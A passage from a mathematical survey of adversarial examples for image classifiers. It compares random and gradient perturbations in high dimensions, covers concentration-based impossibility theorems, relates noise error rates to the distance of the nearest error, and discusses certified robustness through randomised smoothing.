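This bound follows from the geometry of the cap, the part of the ball beyond the boundary. Every point of the cap lies within √(s² − r²) of the boundary point nearest to the input, so the cap fits inside half of a ball of that radius. A ball's volume is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, which gives the exponent. For s = 10r and d = 3,072, the bound is about 10⁻⁷, compared with the 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in the table. Drawing from a ball instead of a Gaussian distribution makes almost no difference,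 because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface.

For a fixed ratio s/r, the probability shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Sutton and colleagues conclude that finding a nearby boundary by sampling takes exponentially many draws, and they extend this criticism to defences that rely on random noise. But if s grows in proportion to r√d, the probability does not shrink. An attacker who can use perturbations √d times the worst-case size therefore needs only a few draws.

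Drawing more random directions reduces the perturbation length an attacker needs, but only slowly. In the flat model with d = 3,072, an attacker with 2,000 draws has an even chance of at least one success when the perturbations are about 16r long. A million draws lower the required length to 11.5r, and a billion to 9.1r. For ImageNet, an even chance with 2,000 draws requires a length of 114r.

Sutton and colleagues then add a distribution of inputs. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 2a apart, and the boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. Even when a is small, almost none of the balls' volume lies in their overlap if the dimension d is high enough. For a = 0.1, d = 3,072 and uniform inputs, their bounds imply that the classifier is wrong on at most one input in ten million, and that all but one in ten million have an adversarial example within 0.2. After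 a random perturbation from a ball of radius 0.2, a random input is on the wrong side of the boundary with probability at most 1 in 40,000. The model also has universal perturbations. A perturbation that pushes one point 0.2 past the boundary also pushes practically every other point in its class across it.

### Experiments on image classifiers

To test these predictions, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, using pixel values from 0 to 1. For every correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the network's loss once, tried 256 equally spaced step lengths up to 5 in that direction, and recorded the shortest step that changed the predicted class. The average length on test images ranged from 0.35 to 1.47, depending on the pair of classes.

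They then took the images on which this attack succeeded and added 2,000 random perturbations to each, drawn from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the recorded length. An image counted as changed if any of the 2,000 draws changed its predicted class. They repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, and on German traffic signs. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, and 20,480 images.

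| Test images | Open to the gradient attack | Changed at 2 times the length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.10% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | about 0 | about 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | about 0 | about 0 | 1.4% |

The first three rows are medians over pairs of neighbouring classes (nine pairs for CIFAR-10). Across all 45 CIFAR-10 pairs, the share of changed images at 10 times the length ranges from 4.73% for deer and horses to 58.79% for dogs and trucks, with a median of 29%.

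A random perturbation 10 times as long as the gradient attack is a weak attack even when it changes the class, because it alters the image so much. For one picture of a cat, the gradient attack had length 1.94 and the random perturbations had length about 19.4, which is an average change of roughly 0.28 per colour value. Of the 2,000 random perturbations, 83 changed the class. Noise √d times as long as a typical attack of length 1 would be as long as the difference between an all-black image and an all-white one.

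Random noise was no more useful for defence. Sutton and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 networks for the nine neighbouring pairs with noise of up to ±1 added to every colour value. Average test accuracy fell from 93.3% to 84.1%, while the share of correctly classified images open to the gradient attack stayed at 90%. The successful attacks became somewhat longer for several pairs. Sutton and colleagues suggest this may be because the less accurate networks already misclassified the images closest to the boundary, which excluded those images from the test.

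### Why random perturbations beat the flat prediction

As the flat model predicts, random perturbations are far weaker than the gradient attack, and weaker still on ImageNet, where the dimension is higher. But the model greatly underestimates how often they succeed. For CIFAR-10 at 10 times the length, it predicts a success probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per draw, so 2,000 draws should change about 3 images in 100,000, whereas they actually changed 40.57% of images.

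One possible reason is that the gradient attack overestimates r. It tests a single direction, so the length it records is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. The error would not have to be large. With 2,000 draws, the flat model gives even odds of success at 16r, which is 10 times the recorded length if that length is 1.6r. The CIFAR-10 results would roughly fit the flat model if the recorded length were at least 1.6r for 40% of the images, 3.3r for 2.6%, and 8r for 0.2%. Overestimates by a factor of 1.6 are quite plausible for an attack that, unlike DeepFool, never recomputes the gradient.

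There is direct evidence that the gradient attack overestimated the distance to the boundary for a few images. Sutton and colleagues also tested random perturbations no longer than the attack's own. If the attack had found the shortest perturbation that changes the classification, none of these could have succeeded, but for birds and cats they changed the classification of 0.26% of the test images, or about four. Rounding may account for these, because the attack tried lengths in steps of about 0.02 and would record 0.02 for an image only 0.001 from the boundary.

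The other possible reason is that the boundary bends towards the image. Suppose that it curves like the inside of a very large sphere of radius ρ. A sideways movement of length s then brings the input closer to the boundary by about s²/(2ρ), and nearly all of a random perturbation is sideways movement. The crossing probability becomes

Φ(−(r − s²/(2ρ))√d/s).

The 40.57% measured at s = 10r requires ρ to be about 134r. So a boundary that looks almost flat over a distance of r can still be curved enough to explain the result, because a slight bend in every direction adds up over thousands of dimensions. The boundary would bend this way, for example, if a network tended to label any very noisy picture as an aeroplane, since noise would then push pictures of other things steadily towards that class.

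Sutton and colleagues also have a theorem for boundaries that are not flat, provided their height above a plane is a Lipschitz function. It yields a small probability only if the slope is less than about r/s. At 10 times the worst-case size, the slope must be below about 0.1, and nobody has shown that these networks' boundaries meet that condition.

The experiments cannot separate the two explanations because they measure neither the curvature nor the true distance. A stronger attack on the same images could help. If it found boundaries 1.6 times closer for a large share of them, the results would still be consistent with the flat model. Overestimation alone is less plausible for ImageNet, because the recorded length would have to be about 11 times too long for the 1% to 3% of images that changed. Some of these images may lie almost exactly between two of the 1,000 classes, where the rounding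 error matters most.

### Inputs that lie very close to the boundary

Sutton and colleagues also give a case in which random perturbations do change the class. The two classes are the halves of a ball of radius 1 cut through its centre, with no gap between them. As in the earlier example of points on a sphere, a linear classifier can classify every point correctly, and a typical point is only about 1/√d from the cut.

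The paper proves that the probability that a random perturbation of fixed size changes the class now stays above a positive constant as d grows. For a perturbation of length s, a direct calculation gives a limit of arctan(s)/π, which is 25% for s = 1 and 3.2% for s = 0.1. If the two halves are separated by any fixed distance, the probability again falls exponentially with d. The paper concludes that random tests miss a classifier's vulnerability because of a margin between the data and the boundary.

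In this example, the difference in success rates at a fixed size disappears, but the random attacker still needs a perturbation longer by a factor of order √d. The formula Φ(−r√d/s) still holds for every point, and the random attacker succeeds only because r shrinks like 1/√d, which stops r√d from growing and keeps the probability the same. In 3,072 dimensions, the median distance to the cut is 0.012, while the random attacker needs a length of 1 to change a quarter of the points.

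### A class region shaped like a ball

A curved boundary can make a perturbation succeed on nearly every input, even if the attacker chose it without looking at the classifier. In the 2022 preprint of *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob and colleagues assume that one class occupies a ball of radius 1, that its inputs are uniform in the ball, and that everything outside belongs to the other class. The attacker fixes any unit vector v and adds εv to every input. The theorem states that this changes the class of at least a share

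1 − exp(−dε²/8)

of the inputs.

To prove this, we shift the whole ball by εv. Inputs that land in the overlap of the original and shifted balls keep their class, and the rest change class. The overlap fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4), so it makes up at most (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2) ≤ exp(−dε²/8) of the original volume. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, at least 97.8% of the inputs change class.

The factor √d remains even though the attacker here needs no gradient and no second attempt, because the gradient attacker also does much better in a ball. The worst-case perturbation points straight outwards and has length r = 1 − ‖x‖. The share of inputs with r greater than ε is (1 − ε)^d, or roughly exp(−dε), so a typical input is about 1/d from the boundary. The table compares the perturbation sizes the two attackers need when d = 3,072. The third column uses the actual volume of the lens, which gives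 a fooling rate of about 2Φ(ε√d/2) − 1.

| Fooling rate | Gradient attacker | Fixed direction | Fixed direction, size guaranteed by the theorem | Ratio of the third column to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00023 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 108 |
| 90% | 0.00075 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 79 |
| 99% | 0.0015 | 0.093 | 0.110 | 62 |

With √d ≈ 55, all three ratios are between one and two times √d. Curvature explains why the fooling rate can approach 100%, even though a fixed perturbation can cross at most half of all randomly oriented flat boundaries. A sideways movement of length ε takes the input outwards by about ε²/2, which matches the typical distance of 1/d when ε is about √(2/d). Curvature thus helps an attacker who uses a fixed direction, but in this example the gap is still of order √d.

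Dohmatob and colleagues extend the result to any compact region (one that is bounded and includes its boundary), again with uniformly distributed inputs. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the region. For every budget ε, some direction has a fooling rate of at least 1 − exp(−dε²/(32R²)). The proof uses the Riesz–Sobolev rearrangement inequality, which implies that when regions of equal volume are shifted by a random vector drawn uniformly from a ball, a ball-shaped region has the largest average overlap with its original position. Any other region therefore has at least as large a fraction of its points moved outside it on average. At least one shift must move out at least that average fraction.

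The extension is weaker than the theorem for the ball in two ways. First, it guarantees only that some direction works. In a very long, thin region, for instance, a move along the long axis leaves most points inside. Second, its constant is worse, since for the unit ball it gives 1/32 in the exponent instead of 1/8.

The 2023 conference version omits both theorems, although its closing remarks still mention compact regions. The omission does not affect the simple bound with 1/8, which the lens argument proves in full. The preprint also states a sharper bound for ε between √(8/d) and 2, but gives two contradictory formulas for it. One multiplies the exponential term by ε√d, and the other, which appears in the theorem, divides by ε√d. The theorem's formula is slightly too strong. At ε = 4/√d, it implies that at most 3.4% of the inputs keep their class, but the true share is 4.6%. Replacing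 the factor 1/(ε√d) with 2/(ε√d) corrects the bound.

A uniform distribution is a strong assumption for photographs, which fill almost none of the volume that a classifier assigns to their class. If the inputs of the class were near the centre of the ball, moving them by 0.1 would not change how any of them is classified. Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that a probability density with a positive lower bound across the region would be enough in place of uniformity, but this condition would also exclude inputs that occupy only a thin part of the region.

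### Attacks that leave the true class unchanged

Another weakness of these geometric models is that their perturbations may not be adversarial examples in the usual sense. In the half-ball example, the classifier is always right, so a perturbation that crosses its boundary also changes the true class. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) therefore study attacks that must leave the true class unchanged in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*.

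In their basic model, a weight vector w* determines the true class through the score w*·x, and a trained linear classifier uses a different weight vector w. An attack is consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true score exactly as it was. The perturbation must then be perpendicular to w*. Under an l2 budget, the best choice lies along the part of w that is perpendicular to w*, whose length is ‖w‖ sin φ, where φ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The shortest consistent attack therefore has length

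r/sin φ.

If the angle φ between the classifier and the truth is 60 degrees, the consistent attack is only 15% longer than the unrestricted attack. At 10 degrees it is 5.8 times as long. In 3,072 dimensions, it is at least √d times as long only when the classifier is within about one degree of the truth. A perfect classifier has φ = 0, so no consistent attack of any size exists.

For Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1, a consistent attack of size at most ε exists with probability 2Φ(ε√d sin φ) − 1. With φ = 60° and d = 3,072, half of the inputs are vulnerable at ε = 0.014. For fixed φ and ε, the probability approaches 1 as the dimension grows. Vilucchio and colleagues similarly calculate that flipping half of the labels in trained classifiers takes an ε of about 1/√d, and simulations with d = 500 agree well with the theory.

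More training data reduces the angle, so it helps against consistent attacks in particular. In their experiments, error fell faster under consistent attacks than under unrestricted ones as the number of training examples per dimension grew. The error under consistent attacks does not reach zero, however, because under their assumptions even the best possible estimate of w* from a finite amount of data per dimension is not exact.

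The effect of adding parameters is less clear. In their second model, the classifier takes as input p features that depend on d hidden variables. As p increases relative to the number of training examples in their simulations, the total error under consistent attacks falls, but the share of inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack and wrong under one rises slightly. For extremely large p, the theory predicts that both trends reverse.

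The definition is strict because a perturbation can change the true score without changing the true class. The results are therefore lower bounds on how vulnerable a linear classifier is to attacks that preserve the label. A random perturbation nearly meets even this strict condition because it is almost perpendicular to w*. But it is usually almost perpendicular to w too, so it still needs about √d times the worst-case size to change the classifier's answer.

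## From an error rate under noise to the distance of the nearest error

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate carries an image across a flat decision boundary at distance r with probability μ = Φ(−r/σ). Turning the formula around gives the distance in terms of the error rate:

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Anyone who can add noise to the image and count the mistakes can therefore calculate the distance to the nearest mistake without using a gradient. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to argue that small adversarial perturbations are unsurprising in networks that still make mistakes on noisy images. In the paper's example, a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away in any number of dimensions. The length of the noise is about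 σ√d, which is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. For that image, the noise is about 24 times as long as the shortest perturbation that causes an error.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for boundaries of any shape. Let E be the set of points the classifier gets wrong, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of the image lands in E. Then the fraction of noisy copies within distance t of E is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ). This bound equals one half at t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of the noisy copies are within that distance of an error.

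| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Half of the noisy copies are within | 99% are within |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 0.71 |

Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise, σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the distance to exceed 5.

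### The clean image at the centre

The theorem covers typical noisy copies, which in 3,072 dimensions are far from the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere inside a ball of radius 5.71 around the clean image and wrong everywhere outside it. At σ = 0.1, 1% of noisy copies land outside the ball, so the error rate is again 1%. The theorem holds because a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from the surface of the ball. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, 25 times the distance that the flat formula gives.

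The formula can also overestimate the distance to the nearest error. A classifier might be wrong in a tiny ball centred 0.01 from the clean image. Noise would practically never land there, so the ball would barely affect the error rate. Without some knowledge of the boundary's shape, an error rate of 1% therefore shows only that the nearest error is at most 5.71 from the clean image.

Ford and colleagues tested whether real boundaries are flat. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and keeps the perturbation within a size limit. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ from the image. The networks included ordinary ones, some trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network trained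 on attacked images, a method called adversarial training.

Most images lay close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted. A boundary that bends towards the image would have this effect, and PGD may also have overestimated the distance. The plots show medians over groups of 50 images, so individual images may fit less well.

A prediction based on the error rate for a single wrong class can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 received the label "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38% of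 the noisy copies in the new class.

A second experiment matched the theorem more closely, because the attacks started from noisy copies instead of the clean image. For all five networks, with 1,000 noisy copies per image, the median distance to an error was close to the largest value the inequality allows. Adversarial training had increased this distance mainly by reducing the error rate under noise.

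MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was an exception. An adversarially trained network withstood small changes to every pixel better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under noise with σ = 0.3 was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that the adversarially trained network seems to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. This cancels small changes but not noise that pushes pixels across the threshold.

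The link to noise was still useful for checking defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Earlier work had shown that these defences obstruct gradient attacks without removing the nearby errors.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Ford and colleagues assume that noise never changes the true class of an image. Without this assumption, the exact definition of an adversarial example matters. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use three definitions from earlier work. Here, c(x) is the true class of x and h(x) is the class the classifier predicts.

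| Definition | A perturbed input x′ counts if | Can a perfect classifier have any? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prediction | h(x′) differs from h(x) | Yes |
| Error region | h(x′) differs from c(x′) | No |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) differs from c(x) | Yes |

For example, suppose an attacker alters a picture of a 7 so much that it really shows a 1. If a classifier correctly answers 7 before and 1 afterwards, its prediction has changed and no longer matches the original digit, but it has made no mistake. The altered picture is therefore an adversarial example under the first and third definitions but not the second. If the classifier instead keeps answering 7, the picture is an adversarial example only under the second definition.

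The definitions are nearly the same when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change the true class. But a theorem that guarantees that a perturbation of a certain length exists does not guarantee that the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged.

### Theorems about every classifier

Several papers from 2018 apply the argument to the whole distribution of inputs instead of the noise around one image. There are results for spheres, generated images and the cube of pixel values, and *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) covers a broad class of spaces called Lévy families. *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) replaces the isoperimetric inequality with a condition that also applies to curved spaces.

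| Paper | Assumption about the inputs | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a unit sphere, error rate μ | Error region | Average distance at most of order −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A function of Gaussian noise with Lipschitz constant L, no predicted class above 50% | Changed prediction | A share of at least 1 − √(π/2) exp(−ε²/2L²) within ε |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Density at most U in the unit cube, the classifier's region for the class at most half the cube | Corrupted instance | A share of at least 1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε) within ε |
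| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Lévy family with constants k₁ and k₂, error rate μ | Error region | At least half within √(ln(k₁/μ)/(k₂d)) |
| Dohmatob | Transport inequality with noise level σ, error rate μ within the class | Corrupted instance | Average distance at most σ(√(2 ln(1/μ)) + √(π/2)) |

Among error sets of a given size on the sphere, a cap is the farthest away on average. In 500 dimensions, the average distance to a cap covering 1% of the surface is only about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million would allow an average distance of about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that made no errors on 20 million random points, and its average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, not far from that limit. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever the error rate was large enough to measure, the average distance was close to the largest possible for that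 rate.

A simpler network shows how errors can be both rare and close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it classifies both spheres perfectly if the length of every axis is in the right range. After training on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points, even though 325 of the 500 axis lengths were outside that range. A random point has small components along all the axes, so the deviations average out. An attacker can move the point along one out-of-range axis, so that the other axes no longer offset its deviation.

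With unlimited training data, the same network found the perfect solution, and a classifier with no error region has no adversarial examples under this definition. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also argues that its method separates the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack and with a modest amount of data. The theorem about spheres therefore shows that errors make a classifier vulnerable, but it does not show that errors are inevitable.

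### Generated images

Fawzi and colleagues consider the distance to the nearest image with a different prediction, so they don't need the classifier to make an error initially. They assume that a function g turns a vector z of independent Gaussian variables into an image. If the classifier predicts no class with probability above one half, then for each class, the vectors z that lead to other predictions have total probability at least one half. By the isoperimetric inequality, most vectors z are close to that set. Since g has Lipschitz constant L, moving z by t changes the image by at most Lt, so most images are close to an image with a different prediction.

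At ε = 2L, the theorem covers at least 83% of images. Whether a perturbation of this size is small depends on the length of the image. With 100 Gaussian variables, L = 1 and images of average length 10, the perturbation is a fifth of the image's length, which is perceptible. With 10,000 variables, the same L and images of length 100, it would be 2%.

The perturbed image in this argument is itself one that g can generate. An attacker who may use any image has more freedom, but Fawzi and colleagues show that this need not shrink the required perturbation by more than a factor of two. Suppose every image x′ gets the predicted class of the generated image nearest to it. If the attacker moves a generated image x by ε to reach x′, the generated image nearest to x′ is at most ε from x′ and so at most 2ε from x. The attack therefore succeeds only if some generated image within 2ε of x has a different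 predicted class.

The theorem also yields perturbations that work on two classifiers at once. If the two disagree on a share q of the images, the share of images guaranteed to have such a perturbation falls by at most 2q, provided that no class is too large. An attacker could therefore, in principle, use one accurate classifier to fool another that they have never seen.

Real networks are much more fragile than the theorem requires. Fawzi and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. Their bound implies that for a quarter of the images, a perturbation with 10% of the image's norm can change the prediction. The corresponding measured figure was about 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The bound is loose because it relies on a cautious estimate of that smoothness, so it leaves most of the observed vulnerability unexplained.

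### Bounded densities in the cube

Shafahi and colleagues assume neither errors nor a generator. If the classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube, the points more than ε from the rest of the cube have a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Only inputs at these points could be safe. Because the density of the class is at most U, the probability that an input from the class falls there is at most U times this volume. The paper's theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct using the proof.

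If the inputs are uniform in the cube, U is 1, and more than 99% of them are misclassified or have an adversarial example within distance 1. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points in the cube are about 23 apart, so this is a strong result. But it weakens very quickly as the class fills less of the cube. If the class fills only a smaller cube with sides of 0.9, U is about e³²⁴, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε is about 10. With sides of 0.5, ε must be about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the full cube. The bound is useless for localised data, which have nearly all their probability in a region of exponentially small volume.

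Shafahi and colleagues discuss other ways a classifier might resist attack. A classifier could answer "don't know" on most of the cube, though an attacker could then push images into that region. Finding the perturbation might also be computationally hard, which would protect a classifier in practice without contradicting the theorem.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. If an attacker changes only a few coordinates, m, the guaranteed share is 1 − 2U exp(−m²/d). With uniform inputs and d = 3,072, changing 128 coordinates is enough to bring this share to 99%. The theorem is much weaker for l∞ perturbations, because some sets grow hardly faster in the l∞ norm than in the l2 norm.

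### Lévy families and transport

In a Lévy family, the points further than t from any set of probability one half have probability at most k₁ exp(−k₂t²d), where distances are scaled so that the space has roughly the same size whatever its dimension d. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this bound in two steps to prove a theorem about error sets with probability much smaller than one half. Let b be a distance at which the bound falls below the error rate μ, and suppose that at least half of all inputs were further than b from every error. Expanding that half by b would leave out a probability smaller than μ, so the expansion would contain an error. Some input in the half would then be within b of an error, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of all inputs are therefore within b of an error, and expanding this larger set reaches nearly all the rest.

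To reach all but a share γ, the attacker needs a budget of

√(ln(k₁/μ)/(k₂d)) + √(ln(k₁/γ)/(k₂d)).

The paper's theorem puts both logarithms under a single root, which is smaller, but the proof supports only this sum.

The result holds for any distribution with independent coordinates, even a heavy-tailed one, if distance is the number of changed coordinates. For d = 3,072 and an error rate of 1%, changing about 170 coordinates is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. However, those changes can be arbitrarily large, and the pixels of a photograph are not independent.

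Dohmatob assumes that the distribution P of a class satisfies Talagrand's transport inequality, W(ν, P) ≤ σ√(2 KL(ν, P)) for every distribution ν. The transport distance W(ν, P) is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move probability to turn P into ν. The relative entropy KL(ν, P) measures how different the probabilities under ν and P are. Gaussian distributions satisfy the inequality, as do uniform distributions on spheres and smooth transformations of both.

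The distance bound follows from a classical argument by Katalin Marton. Let B be the set of errors and A the set of points further than ε from it. Restricting P to B gives a distribution with relative entropy ln(1/P(B)), and likewise for A. Turning one restricted distribution into the other means moving all the probability by more than ε, so the triangle inequality gives

ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/P(B))) + σ√(2 ln(1/P(A))).

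If ε exceeds the first term by t, then P(A) is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). For an error rate of 1%, the first term is 3.03σ, whereas the isoperimetric inequality shows that at least half of a Gaussian distribution lies within 2.33σ of an error. The more general method gives a larger distance, but only by a modest factor.

Dohmatob also states an l∞ version in which the change to each coordinate is smaller by a factor of √d. This version cannot hold for every classifier. One counterexample is a classifier on Gaussian inputs that errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33σ. In 3,072 dimensions, the l∞ version would allow a change of 0.055σ per coordinate, which raises the error rate only from 1% to about 1.2%.

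### Forcing a particular wrong answer

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the network to output one particular class, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. The region for that class may fill much less than half of the cube, so the argument of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply directly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend it by assuming that the classifier gives every class at least a volume V₀, which does not shrink as d grows.

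Their proof uses the same two-step expansion as the theorem on Lévy families. Expanding the target's region by

ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

makes it cover at least half of the cube. Expanding by a further ε leaves at most a volume of exp(−πε²). If the source class has density at most U, at least a share 1 − U exp(−πε²) of its inputs can therefore reach the target within ε + ε₀. The extra cost of choosing the target is at most ε₀, whatever the dimension. With V₀ = 1/1,000, it is 1.48.

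Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues express this in terms of the mean squared change per coordinate, ε²/d. If that quantity stays fixed, ε grows like √d, so the fixed extra length ε₀ becomes negligible in comparison. But ε₀ may not be negligible at realistic sizes. In their experiments, the mean squared change is typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, which for an ImageNet photograph corresponds to an ε between 0.39 and 3.9. An ε₀ of 1.48 would lengthen the perturbation by 38% at the upper end and make it nearly five times as long at the lower end.

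The assumption about volumes is also hard to justify. With m classes, the average region has volume 1/m. But a classifier can be accurate on photographs and still assign almost none of the cube to some classes, because photographs fill almost none of it.

In practice, targeted attacks needed moderately larger perturbations than untargeted ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked networks trained on the same images at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and compared the perturbation sizes needed for a 90% success rate. Averaged over the targets, targeted perturbations were 1.5 to 2 times as long. From the lowest to the highest resolution, the ratio fell from 1.95 to 1.5 for pictures of seeds and from 1.9 to 1.6 for pictures of food. For a task of identifying which AI system had generated a picture, it fell at first and then rose to 2.0. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues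 suggest that ratios of such tiny perturbations are numerically unstable.

### Using noise to certify a classifier

The same formula can also provide a guarantee of robustness. Randomised smoothing, the method of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), turns an existing base classifier into a new one. To classify x, the smoothed classifier considers noisy copies of x and returns the class that the base classifier assigns most often. If that class has probability p > 1/2, no perturbation shorter than

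σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

To see why, let A be the set of points to which the base classifier assigns the winning class. An attacker who shifts x by δ also shifts the centre of the noise, which changes the probability that a noisy input lands in A. At any point y, the ratio of the new noise density to the old one depends only on how far y lies along δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all sets with probability p before the shift, the one that loses the most probability is therefore a half-space facing away from δ. Its probability after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), so A's probability is at least this large. As long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the winning class keeps more than half of the votes.

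With p = 99% and σ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.23, the same as the distance in the example of Ford and colleagues. The two results are compatible. Their example shows that at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error by the base classifier, while the certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within 0.23 of the clean image.

Sutton and colleagues criticised defences based on random noise because sampling almost never finds the nearby errors, but smoothing does not need to find them. An error region too small for noise to hit is also too small to affect the vote, even if it lies right next to the image. The samples only have to estimate p, and the guaranteed distance then follows from the bound on how fast p can change. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an attacker can still fool the base classifier, however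 well it performs on noisy copies.

The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same class, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 3.8σ. A million copies raise this only to about 4.3σ. The base classifier has to recognise images with noise of length σ√d, which is about 15 times the 3.8σ radius for CIFAR-10 and 100 times for ImageNet.

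More noise therefore allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several noise levels and tested each network at the level it was trained on. The table shows the certificate applied to their results. The fourth column gives the radius for an image whose p equals the network's average accuracy, and the last column gives the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify.

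| σ | Length of the noise | Accuracy on noisy test images | Radius at that accuracy | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.4 | 94.8% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.075 | 4.2 | 90.4% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.15 | 8.3 | 77.5% | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 62.2% | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Easy images have a higher p than average and so get larger radii, but for an image of average difficulty, adding noise no longer increases the radius once σ reaches 0.25.

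The dimension matters even more for l∞ attacks. A change of 8/255 in every coordinate, a common limit in experiments, has an l2 length of 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 12.2 for ImageNet. Certifying a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 samples would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a colour value.

Part of the limit comes from the certificate, which uses only p from the base classifier. Suppose again that the base classifier is right inside a large ball around the image and wrong outside it, but the ball's radius is now 10% greater than the typical length of the noise. In 3,072 dimensions, the smoothed classifier stays correct until the image has moved by about 25σ. The formula would certify 7.7σ if p were known exactly, and only 3.8σ if p were estimated from 100,000 samples. It cannot certify more than 7.7σ from p alone, because if the base classifier were instead right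 on a half-space with the same p, the smoothed classifier's answer would change at that distance.

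## Attacks confined to a random subspace

An attacker who can only move along one random line typically needs a perturbation of order √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation in the full d-dimensional space. If the attacker can instead choose the best perturbation within a random k-dimensional subspace, this factor falls to about √(d/k).

To derive this, let V be the subspace and v the unit vector along the gradient. The projection of v onto V, written Π_V v, is the part of v that lies in V. A perturbation inside V changes a linear f only through this part of the gradient. To reach a flat boundary at distance r, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length

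r/‖Π_V v‖.

We now need the length of the projection. Rotations preserve lengths, so we can replace the fixed v and random V with a random unit vector u and the subspace of the first k coordinates. The squares of u's d coordinates sum to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the squared length of the projection averages k/d. The length is a Lipschitz function of u with L = 1, because a projection never increases distances. The concentration inequality for the sphere therefore implies that the length varies only by order 1/√d. Its typical value, √(k/d), is √k times as large, so for large k the projection has nearly the same length from one draw of the subspace to another.

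For k = 100 and d = 3,072, the subspace contains 0.18 of the gradient's length, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length about 5.5r. For k = 1,665 and d = 150,528, the fraction is 0.105 and the required perturbation length is 9.5r. The table gives the required length as a multiple of r, with the range that covers 95% of random subspaces.

| k | CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | ImageNet, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
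| 10 | 17.5 (12 to 31) | 123 (86 to 215) |
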